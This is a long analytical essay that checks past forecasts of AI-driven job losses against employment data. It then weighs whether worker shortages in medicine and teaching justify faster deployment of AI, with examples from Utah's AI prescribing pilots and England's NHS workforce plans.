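The supposedly vulnerable occupations grew slightly faster than the rest of the economy. Handel found no sign that job losses had sped up since 1999. Ten occupations that earlier computing had probably not affected, such as truck drivers and janitors, grew 13.9 percent as a group.

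The BLS projection missed the 2018 total for the whole list by only 0.3 percent, but large errors for individual occupations cancel out in that total. For the 26 occupations with full data, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 18 percent, or 10 percent when weighted by occupation size. BLS also greatly underestimated the decline in jobs for programmers, telemarketers and journalists, though some of the programmers were probably reclassified as software developers.

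Handel also calculated how unusual the job losses in a mass automation forecast would be. An occupation that shrinks by a quarter each decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in twenty years. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of all jobs, shrank that fast. This is a useful baseline for any AI forecast, though Handel compared it with a 47 percent fall in total jobs, which Frey and Osborne never forecast. His data also end in 2019, before language models could do much office work.

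### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose neural network research led to today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would be better at the job within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

A student who ignored the advice and started medical school that year would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025. US hospitals offered about 1,200 radiology training places in 2025, a record. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, while prices rose about 36 percent. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest US hospital systems, had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to more than 400.

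Radiologists use AI, and about three quarters of the AI medical devices that US regulators had authorized by 2025 were for radiology. But most of these tools look for one kind of finding in one kind of scan, and reading scans is only part of the job. Doctors have also been ordering more scans, so time saved on each one goes into reading more of them.

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right about the direction, but his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, because a country that had followed it would now have almost no newly qualified ones.

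### The World Economic Forum's counts

Every few years, the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, asks large employers how they expect their workforces to change, and scales up the answers to estimate how many millions of jobs will be lost and created. Its *Future of Jobs* reports are probably the most common source of headlines about AI and work.

| Edition | Target year | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
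|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 7.1 | 2.0 | −5.1 |
| 2018 | 2022 | 75 | 133 | +58 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 85 | 97 | +12 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 83 | 69 | −14 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 92 | 170 | +78 |

Three of the target years have passed, but none of the forecasts can be scored properly. No statistical agency records why a job disappeared, so the forecast losses and gains can't be checked against actual figures. They are also small next to ordinary turnover, since workers in the United States alone leave or lose more than 60 million jobs a year.

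The net change is easier to check, at least roughly. The 2016 edition covered 15 large economies, including the United States, where employers added more than 11 million jobs between January 2015 and February 2020. A net loss of 5.1 million jobs across all 15 therefore looks very unlikely, at least before the pandemic. However, the Forum was counting jobs affected by the trends it asked about, not total employment.

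The net change in jobs forecast by the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report has changed sign three times in five editions. Differences in coverage and method explain some of this, but readers should still give little weight to the latest forecast, a gain of 78 million jobs. The report relies on a survey of employers, who know their own hiring plans for a year or two but can't know how many people will work in five years at companies that don't exist yet.

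### Exposed occupations in 2025 and 2026

The older forecasts mostly concern robots and earlier software. For current AI, the simplest evidence is employment in occupations BLS has flagged as exposed. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in 18 such occupations, which have about 10 million jobs, fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs, for the second year running.

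If the 18 occupations had grown as fast as all others, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs, which is a noticeable gap for one year but a very small part of the labor market. The annual BLS survey behind such figures pools employers' answers from three years, so sudden changes show up slowly in its results.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that 18 occupations related to AI and information technology will together gain about 265,000 jobs over the decade. That is growth of 2.9 percent, almost the same as the 3.1 percent projected for all occupations. The total includes a gain of 267,700 software developers and a loss of 153,700 customer service representatives. These may not be the same 18 occupations discussed above, but if they are, the first year was worse than the bureau projected.

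### Young workers

The strongest sign of an effect so far is among people aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment in each through June 2026.

Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of these young workers had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure combines the two:

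Shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

The number of young people in jobs exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the number in less exposed jobs. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the number in exposed jobs fell by less than 19 percent. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and pay has hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

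Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy. Total employment in their sample rose about 6 percent over the same period, and employment in the most exposed group rose about 4 percent. This is consistent with the shortfall among young workers because they are a small group. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) reports that in a similar ADP sample, young workers hold 7.4 percent of jobs and the two most exposed groups account for 66 percent. If young workers are spread across occupations as other workers are, a 19 percent shortfall among those in the two most exposed groups is less than 1 percent of all jobs in the sample.

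The gap has grown, but by less than the headlines suggest. The first version of the study reported a 13 percent decline and the next one 16 percent, both after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. The current version uses a simpler measure without that adjustment, and on that measure the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. The case for AI is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and appears where people use AI to replace work. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar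 and Chen (2026) add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

Earlier recessions give another reason for doubt. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public data to measure how much worse young workers had done relative to older ones in AI-exposed industries than in other industries. By the end of 2025 the gap was about 16 percent. They then applied the same exposure scores to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and the years that followed, when generative AI like ChatGPT did not exist, and found gaps of about 15 and 18 percent. Young people seem to lose out in industries with high AI exposure scores when hiring slows.

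This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because the recent gap is unusually large for a period without a recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, but this time their numbers held steady or grew slightly. A second public source, the monthly household survey, shows a gap of about 12 percent, but that gap almost disappears when Meng and Chen give every occupation and state equal weight. They conclude that they can't attribute the decline to AI.

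### Do the firms that use AI hire fewer people?

If AI is replacing young workers, firms that use it should be hiring fewer of them than firms that don't. Denmark has the best data for checking this. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

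The average effect on pay and hours was zero, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Employment of young Danes had also fallen in occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer young workers than workplaces that didn't. Most of the Danish decline must therefore come from something other than chatbots, or from something that affects all firms.

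This result has two limits. The records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could finish a day's programming work. And about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to support it, so the comparison group was also exposed to AI. If AI lowers hiring everywhere at once, for instance because managers expect to need fewer junior workers, comparing workplaces will not show it.

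By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whose work the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes, found that junior employment in the US fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. But firms that planned to shrink may have been more likely to adopt AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could account for the fall in junior hiring. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had dropped most in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but the number of contracts ending had also dropped most in those occupations. Total employment was no different at firms that used AI heavily than at other firms.

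The class of 2026 offers a cleaner test because there was a forecast for it. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that this year's college graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the household survey for June, July and August, when graduates' unemployment is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by almost two points but did not change the result.

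A survey of this size can miss a modest increase in unemployment, so it is better evidence against a crisis than against a small effect. It also doesn't contradict the payroll records, because graduates who can't get programming jobs and take work in less exposed fields lower employment in exposed jobs without adding to unemployment.

### Have AI forecasts been too slow and job forecasts too fast?

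A common summary of this record is that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly it will replace workers. The first half is well supported for language, mathematics and programming. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict AI's score a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13 percent, and the best model scored about 50. In 2022, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies' models achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

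The 2013 ratings had the same fault. They gave software developers about a 4 percent chance of being automatable, among the lowest of any occupation. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI went from solving 4.4 percent of the problems on a standard programming test in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. In programming, AI has already reached the "slow" scenario for 2030 that economists considered in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

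Forecasts about the physical world have instead been too early. Carmakers and technologists promised widespread self-driving cars by about 2020, but driverless taxis still operate in only a limited number of cities. Hinton's five-year timeline for radiology was also too short, even for his narrower claim about images.

Whether forecasts overstated or understated job losses has depended on who made them. People who started from the technology, as Hinton did, expected jobs to disappear sooner than they have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he expected more displacement by now. People who started from past employment often made the opposite mistake in occupations that did shrink. BLS projected small declines for programmers, telemarketers and photographic process workers, and the actual declines were three to fourteen times as large. Forecasts that understate job losses rarely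 make headlines, so the misses that people remember are mostly the alarming ones.

The forecasts whose target dates have passed cover years when AI could do only a little of the work involved. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because the AI of 2021 wasn't good enough. So the record is weak evidence that today's forecasts are also too fast. It's better to check what each forecast assumes AI can do and whether it allows time for employers to change.

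### Forecasts that are still open

| Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 47 percent of US jobs automatable | 2013 | about 2033 |
| Osborne and others: about a fifth of US workers in vulnerable occupations | 2017 | 2030 |
| World Economic Forum: 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created | 2025 | 2030 |
| Dario Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | May 2025 | 2026 to 2030 |
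| BLS: customer service jobs down 5.5 percent, software developers up 15.8 percent | 2025 | 2034 |
| Karger and colleagues: 55 percent of adults in the labor force if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | June 2026 | 2047 to 2050 |

The last of these is a forecast of capability. The panel's median expert chose 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) chose 2047, both assuming that it happens this century. "Top professionals" means those better than 90 percent of their colleagues. Capability forecasts in mathematics and programming have often been too slow, so these dates may be too late for office work in particular, though AI is less likely to reach that standard early in every occupation, as the forecast requires.

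Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the boldest employment forecast. As Humlum and Vestergaard describe it, AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment was still far below 10 percent when the first year ended in May 2026, so the early end of the range was wrong. The forecast as a whole stays open until May 2030.

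US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but the losses don't look like the effect of AI. Leisure and hospitality, where AI can do little of the work, lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturing gained 13,000 with help from investment in AI. Pay rose 3 percent over the year, less than prices.

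The unemployment rate can also understate job losses, because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. The US labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. Certainly not all of those people lost jobs to AI, but even counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent. Reaching 10 percent by May 2030 would require about 10 million more unemployed people. The rate rose by five points in under two years during the 2008–09 recession, so there is time for this to happen, but it would take a larger shock.

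The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to score, since there is no agreed count of them and Amodei said only that AI "could" eliminate half. The closest measure is the gap for young workers in exposed occupations. As a naive baseline, if the gap kept growing at its recent rate of four percentage points in eleven months, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, a very serious loss for young people but still short of half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't forecast whether the gap will widen, stabilize or close, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the figures every month.

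The lab also tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the whole economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the strong ones is the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, a trend that began long before AI. Growth in total factor productivity, the output gained beyond what extra workers and equipment explain, is in line with recent years. If Amodei is right, that growth rate should start to climb well before 2030.

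## How to test the argument that a shortage justifies faster AI deployment

Shortage projections and AI forecasts often appear together in arguments about regulation. The argument is that a country has too few doctors or teachers and AI can do some of their work, so regulators should let people use it sooner.

Utah made a version of this argument when it began letting an AI system from the startup Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor for patients with chronic conditions in December 2025. State officials saw the pilot partly as a response to workforce shortages (Salivio, *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors*, 2026). Supporters expected it to help most in rural areas, where doctors are scarce (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

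The UK government made a milder version of the argument in its 10 Year Health Plan for England's National Health Service, released in July 2025. The plan described staff with too little time for patients and promised to spread AI faster, partly by "streamlining AI regulation." In the United States, *Addressing the physician shortage* (Mercado, 2025), by a medical student, cited a projected shortage of 37,800 to 124,000 doctors by 2034 and argued that AI could let each doctor look after more patients. But Mercado also wanted regulators to check that AI works in all kinds of clinics, so someone can believe that there is a shortage and that AI would help without wanting looser rules.

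To conclude that regulators should ease the rules now, someone has to show that:

- the occupation is short of workers, or soon will be;
- AI can do the missing work well enough;
- pay, training, migration and other remedies are too slow or too small;
- the current rules are what keeps AI out, and easing them would do more good than harm.

### What kind of shortage it is

A shortage figure can measure demand or need, and the two support different policies. In 2023 NHS England estimated that the health service was already short of about 150,000 full-time-equivalent workers, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS England's modelling for the Long Term Workforce Plan* (2024). NHS England's *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan* (2023) put the vacancies reported by local services at about 112,000. The estimate is about a third larger than the number of vacancies, so part of it probably measures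 need.

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, measures need differently, by comparing the UK's 3.4 doctors per 1,000 people with Germany's 4.6. The union chose Germany's ratio as the standard. In a tax-funded service the government decides how many posts to pay for, so it can also make a projected shortage disappear by planning for fewer staff.

The place and date of the shortage matter too. A shortage of doctors in rural Utah would be a reason to ease a rule there, not across the country. A shortage projected for ten years from now leaves time to run a trial first. Mercado's figure was for nine years ahead, and the AAMC had replaced it with a lower range a year before the article appeared.

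### Whether AI does the work that is short

Doctronic's system only renews prescriptions that a human doctor has already written. A rural patient who has never found a doctor therefore can't use it, though one whose doctor has retired can.

The system could still help by freeing doctors' time. Prescription renewals are a large part of health care's daily administrative load, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. If a doctor spends 2 hours of a 40-hour week on renewals and AI takes over 80 percent of that work, the doctor gains 1.6 hours, or 4 percent of the week. That would be useful, but it would fill only a small part of a serious shortage, and only if the doctor spends the time on patients.

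England's government has several plans for the time AI saves. In the 10 Year Health Plan, it valued the time that technology could free at £13 billion, and it wants staff to use some of that time for research as well as for patients. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI so that staff could spend time with patients instead of on administration. But the review was part of a digital overhaul meant to reduce spending, according to Pye (2026) in *Budget 2026*. These plans conflict because a nurse can't spend the same hour on both patients and research, and can't spend it on either if it is cut from the payroll.

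The tasks AI does best may also not be the ones that lack workers. An AI scribe, which writes up consultations, doesn't help a ward that lacks nurses to wash and feed patients. Mercado adds that many tools are built for large hospitals with good electronic records, so they may work worst in the small rural clinics where staff are hardest to find.

### What other remedies could do in the same time

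Doctors take longer to train than other staff. According to the AAMC, a registered nurse needs two to four years of training and an advanced practice nurse another two to four. A shortage projected ten years ahead leaves time to train both.

England also has doctors waiting for postgraduate training. Applications per place rose from 1.9 in 2019 to nearly 5 in 2024, partly because the country had added medical school places without adding enough postgraduate ones. Doctors can apply for more than one place, so there are fewer doctors per place than these figures suggest. Still, extra postgraduate places would produce specialists years sooner than a new medical school would. The government has promised 1,000 more postgraduate places over three years.

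Keeping existing staff at work is faster still. The government wants to cut sickness absence in the NHS from 5.1 to 4.1 percent, which would put about 1 percent more staff at work on a typical day. Yearly staff turnover at Buckinghamshire Healthcare, a hospital trust that expanded flexible working and career coaching, fell from 14.6 percent in July 2022 to 10.4 percent in April 2025. That is 420 fewer departures a year for every 10,000 workers. Some of those people would have moved to other NHS employers, so the gain for the whole country would be smaller.

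Some remedies would have little effect. Cutting the dropout rate among student nurses and midwives by one percentage point would add only about 300 a year. Higher pay could do more. HRSA estimated in 2004 that a sustained rise in relative pay would halve its projected nursing shortage, but raising pay is expensive in a service that spends most of its budget on staff.

Nurses can also take on more of doctors' work. In England they already prescribe and do some diagnosis, and the regulator plans to consult on standards for advanced practice in 2027–28. This moves some of the shortage from doctors to nurses. Applications per nursing place in England have fallen from about three to two in a decade.

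Recruiting abroad is probably the fastest way to add trained staff, but England plans to cut it to below 10 percent of new staff (Rolewicz 2025, *Plan B*). There are good reasons for the cut, but it is a policy choice, so it isn't evidence that only AI can fill the gap.

Together these remedies could probably close a modest shortage within a decade. They would do little for a patient who needs care this month, and this is the best reason to want AI sooner.

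### The case for moving fast

Without AI, many people in the places that the US government designates as short of primary care doctors face a long wait for care or get none. Regulators may also be too cautious, because harm from a product they approved is easier to see than harm from delaying one.

AI may already diagnose better than many doctors. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October, in which Microsoft's system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. Generalists rarely see such cases, but on more typical emergency cases the system was still right more often, 80 percent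 of the time to the physicians' 47 percent.

These results are strong evidence about diagnosis but weaker evidence about care, because real patients forget symptoms or can't get to a test, and someone has to examine and treat them. It would take a trial in clinics to find out how much of the advantage remains.

If the case for deploying a medical AI system would hold without a doctor shortage, the shortage hardly matters, and regulators should approve the system even where doctors are plentiful. The shortage makes a difference only if the AI is worse than a doctor but better than no care. In that case, it matters whether the people using it could otherwise see a doctor.

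Suppose AI makes the right decision for 90 percent of patients and a doctor for 95 percent. Count a right decision as a gain of 1, no care as 0, and a wrong decision as a loss. AI then does more good than harm only if enough of its users would otherwise have had no care:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Share of users who must otherwise lack care (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 43 |

A service that mostly attracts people who already have a doctor is still worthwhile if its mistakes do little damage, but if they are dangerous, nearly half its users must have no other care for it to be worthwhile. Many people with a doctor would probably switch to a cheap and quick app, so a regulator who relies on the shortage to justify deployment should limit the service to people or places without doctors, at least at first.

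### Utah's staged pilots

Utah waived some of its licensing rules for AI prescribing but attached conditions. One of its later pilots, with Nolla Health, began in October 2026. The AI can write a patient's first prescription, but only for acne and only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The waiver lasts 12 months. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't sell patients' data or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

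The stated aims of this pilot were better access and lower costs, not relief of a shortage, according to 102.5 The Lake's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026). The agreement's section on purpose refers to the state's program for learning about AI and doesn't mention a shortage. A shortage was one of several reasons for the Doctronic pilot. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that state officials also hoped to lower costs and reduce missed medications, and that Margaret Busse, who runs the Utah Department of Commerce, wanted to support entrepreneurs whose AI tools challenge current rules.

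The stages limit the damage from a bad system, but they can't detect rare errors. If reviewers find no serious error among a number of patients, the true rate could still be as high as:

Highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of patients reviewed

This is a standard approximation at 95 percent confidence. For Nolla's first 500 patients it gives 0.6 percent, which is probably acceptable for acne creams. Doctronic's system covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Doctors review renewals for its first 250 patients before they go through and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Even 1,250 patients without a serious error would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.24 percent, or 240 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals. Doctors make mistakes with renewals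 too, so the state would need their error rate for comparison.

The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* reports that the launch of the Doctronic pilot surprised Utah's medical licensing board. In April 2026 the board asked the state to halt the pilot over safety risks, but the state refused. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, accepted that the step looks modest and could help patients, but called the state's approach flawed and urged wariness because similar pilots are due to follow. Neither objection shows that the system is unsafe, but a state that leaves out its licensing board goes without the people best placed to decide when the next stage should begin.

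### Three trials of AI tutors

In teaching, the argument would be that AI tutors can make up for missing teachers. About 1 in 8 US teaching posts is vacant or held by someone not fully certified, according to the Learning Policy Institute. Three randomized trials of AI tutors from 2026 had conflicting results.

| Trial | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* | Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Math scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
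| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* | 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. The trials differ in so many ways that nobody yet knows why their results differ. Students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers led its use and students gained more than a year of typical progress, with stronger students gaining the most.

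The Sierra Leone result is the best evidence for AI tutors, but poor evidence that they can replace teachers. None of the three trials compared students who had an AI tutor but no qualified teacher with students who had neither, which is the comparison that matters for a school that can't fill a teaching post. A ministry that wants to rely on AI tutors because of a shortage should first run that trial in the schools with the worst shortages. The trial would also show whether weaker students fall further behind.

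### Training fewer people because AI is coming

Some planners instead expect AI to do much of the work and conclude that the country needs fewer workers. England's government is close to reasoning this way about the whole health service.

The 2023 workforce plan would have doubled medical school places and nearly doubled nurse training places by 2031/32, according to the Health Foundation. The plan implied that NHS staff would grow by 60 percent by 2036–37, when the NHS would employ 1 in 11 workers in England. In the 10 Year Health Plan, the government called that future "a fiction" and promised fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected, with each achieving more.

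A draft of the new NHS workforce plan, leaked in May 2026, called the old targets "a path to financial ruin" and said AI could "completely substitute" for some roles, according to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*. The draft proposed that staff numbers grow 1.1 to 2 percent a year, compared with 2.6 to 2.9 percent in the 2023 plan. The number of nurses would rise by 50,000 over about a decade instead of 170,000 to 190,000, according to the Royal College of Nursing's *NHS workforce plan 'must be paused'* (2026).

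The difference in yearly growth compounds. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the NHS would have 11 percent fewer staff after ten years than under the 2023 plan. To provide the same care, each worker would have to do about 12 percent more than that plan assumed. The next table shows what share of all NHS working time would have to involve AI for AI alone to produce this gain, using the range of productivity gains in the studies that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes.

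| Gain in output per hour on tasks with AI (%) | Time saved on those tasks (%) | Share of all working time AI must reach (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 | 85 |
| 30 | 23 | 48 |
| 60 | 38 | 30 |

Newer AI systems will probably save more time than those in the studies, and AI may improve a lot over ten years. The government also counts on treating more patients outside hospitals and on a better mix of skills among staff, so AI doesn't have to produce the whole gain. But much NHS work is physical, and using AI in half of all working time would require using it in a large share of nursing.

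The government has a fair point about the 2023 plan. The draft notes that the number of doctors had risen 50 percent in a decade without better access or outcomes for patients. But the draft doesn't call for less growth in every role. The GP magazine Pulse reports from it that up to 49,000 more GPs might be needed by 2035, an increase of 23 percent. The 49,000 is probably the new total, because if it were the increase, England would already have more than 200,000 GPs. Even so, 23 percent is much faster growth than the 4 percent in the 2023 plan.

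The draft's critics mostly dispute the evidence. The BMA called it a "massive, dangerous gamble." In June, six unions and professional bodies asked the government to pause the plan, arguing that it could overstate how much AI would save in the near term. They also asked planners not to assume that today's workforce is the right size. US projections made the same assumption, which hid existing shortages. These organizations represent staff, who gain from higher staffing, but the Treasury also has an interest in the outcome because it gains from lower staffing. The King's Fund, a health think tank, accepted lower growth as a valid political choice but said the government must show why it expects fewer staff to be enough.

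The government hasn't yet done so. As of December 3, 2026, the workforce plan was due in the new year, according to PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026). The review of NHS productivity and AI that the chancellor announced in October could supply the missing evidence, and ministers would do well to finish it before they set the staffing numbers.

Fewer staff needn't mean fewer training places, since England also plans to recruit less from abroad. The government has so far announced extra places, including 2,000 nursing apprenticeships. If it cuts training and AI saves less time than hoped, the resulting shortage would be a new reason to ease safeguards on AI.

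### The cost of being wrong in each direction

Suppose planners expect AI to arrive and train 1,000 fewer people a year for five years, then discover in year 5 that they were wrong. From then on they train 1,000 more a year than they did before the cut. If nobody leaves the occupation early, the length of training determines what happens:

| Length of training | Workers missing in year 5 | Workers missing at the worst point | Year in which the gap closes |
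|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3,000 | 5,000 in year 7 | 12 |
| 6 years | 0 | 5,000 in year 10 | 15 |
| 12 years | 0 | 5,000 in year 16 | 21 |

If training takes 12 years and planners realize seven years before a shortage begins that they are training too few people, they can't avoid it through training alone. New trainees would qualify too late. Canada's 1993 cut in medical school places had this kind of delay. During the shortage, patients wait longer or go without care.

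The opposite mistake is to keep training people whose work AI then makes unnecessary. That leaves 5,000 surplus workers who have lost years to training, and the public has paid for their education. The harm is real, as English doctors competing for postgraduate places have found, but most of the surplus workers can find other work, and patients lose little. In health care it therefore makes sense to keep training people until productivity has measurably risen.

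This reasoning is weakest for doctors, because someone who starts college in 2027 won't practice independently until around 2040, and AI will be much better by then. Planners can delay decisions about later stages of training, as the Dutch do with GPs. The reasoning is also weaker for jobs such as programming, where a worker shortage doesn't put lives at risk.

A regulator can usually reverse an approval faster than a college can replace missing graduates. Utah's waiver for Nolla, for example, ends after a year unless the parties extend it. But an approval becomes harder to withdraw once clinics have cut staff because of it. Approving AI for a limited time while continuing to train workers costs more than doing either alone, but it avoids the worst result, in which AI performs poorly and too few trained workers are left to do the work.

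### A checklist, applied to the Doctronic pilot

Someone who hears that a shortage justifies faster use of AI can ask the questions below. The answers use Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah as an example.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the shortage a measured number, and does it count need or demand? | Officials cited shortages, but Utah's explanation of why the pilot matters relies on administrative load and delays, not a number. |
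| Where is the shortage, and when? | Supporters point to rural areas today, so it isn't a distant projection. |
| Does AI do the work that is short, for the people who lack it? | Partly. It frees some of doctors' time, but patients need a doctor's prescription first. |
| Has anyone compared AI with what those people have now? | The reviews check its decisions against a doctor's judgment. For a patient without a doctor, the right comparison is running out of medicine. |
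| Could another remedy do the same by the same date? | Probably. Nurses or pharmacists could handle many routine renewals if the state let them. |
| Do the rules keep AI out? | Yes. The pilot depends on a waiver of licensing laws. |
| Who gains if people believe in the shortage? | Doctronic and other AI companies, which the state wants to attract. Doctors may gain if the pilot fails. |
| Would anyone notice a failure, and could they undo it? | Reviews would catch common errors but miss rare ones. The state can end the waiver, but it refused when its licensing board asked. |

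The pilot is a reasonable test of whether AI can make renewals cheaper and more reliable, but the shortage adds little to the case for it. The shortage would add more if Utah first offered the service to patients whose doctor has retired or moved away, and measured how many would otherwise have stopped taking their medicine.
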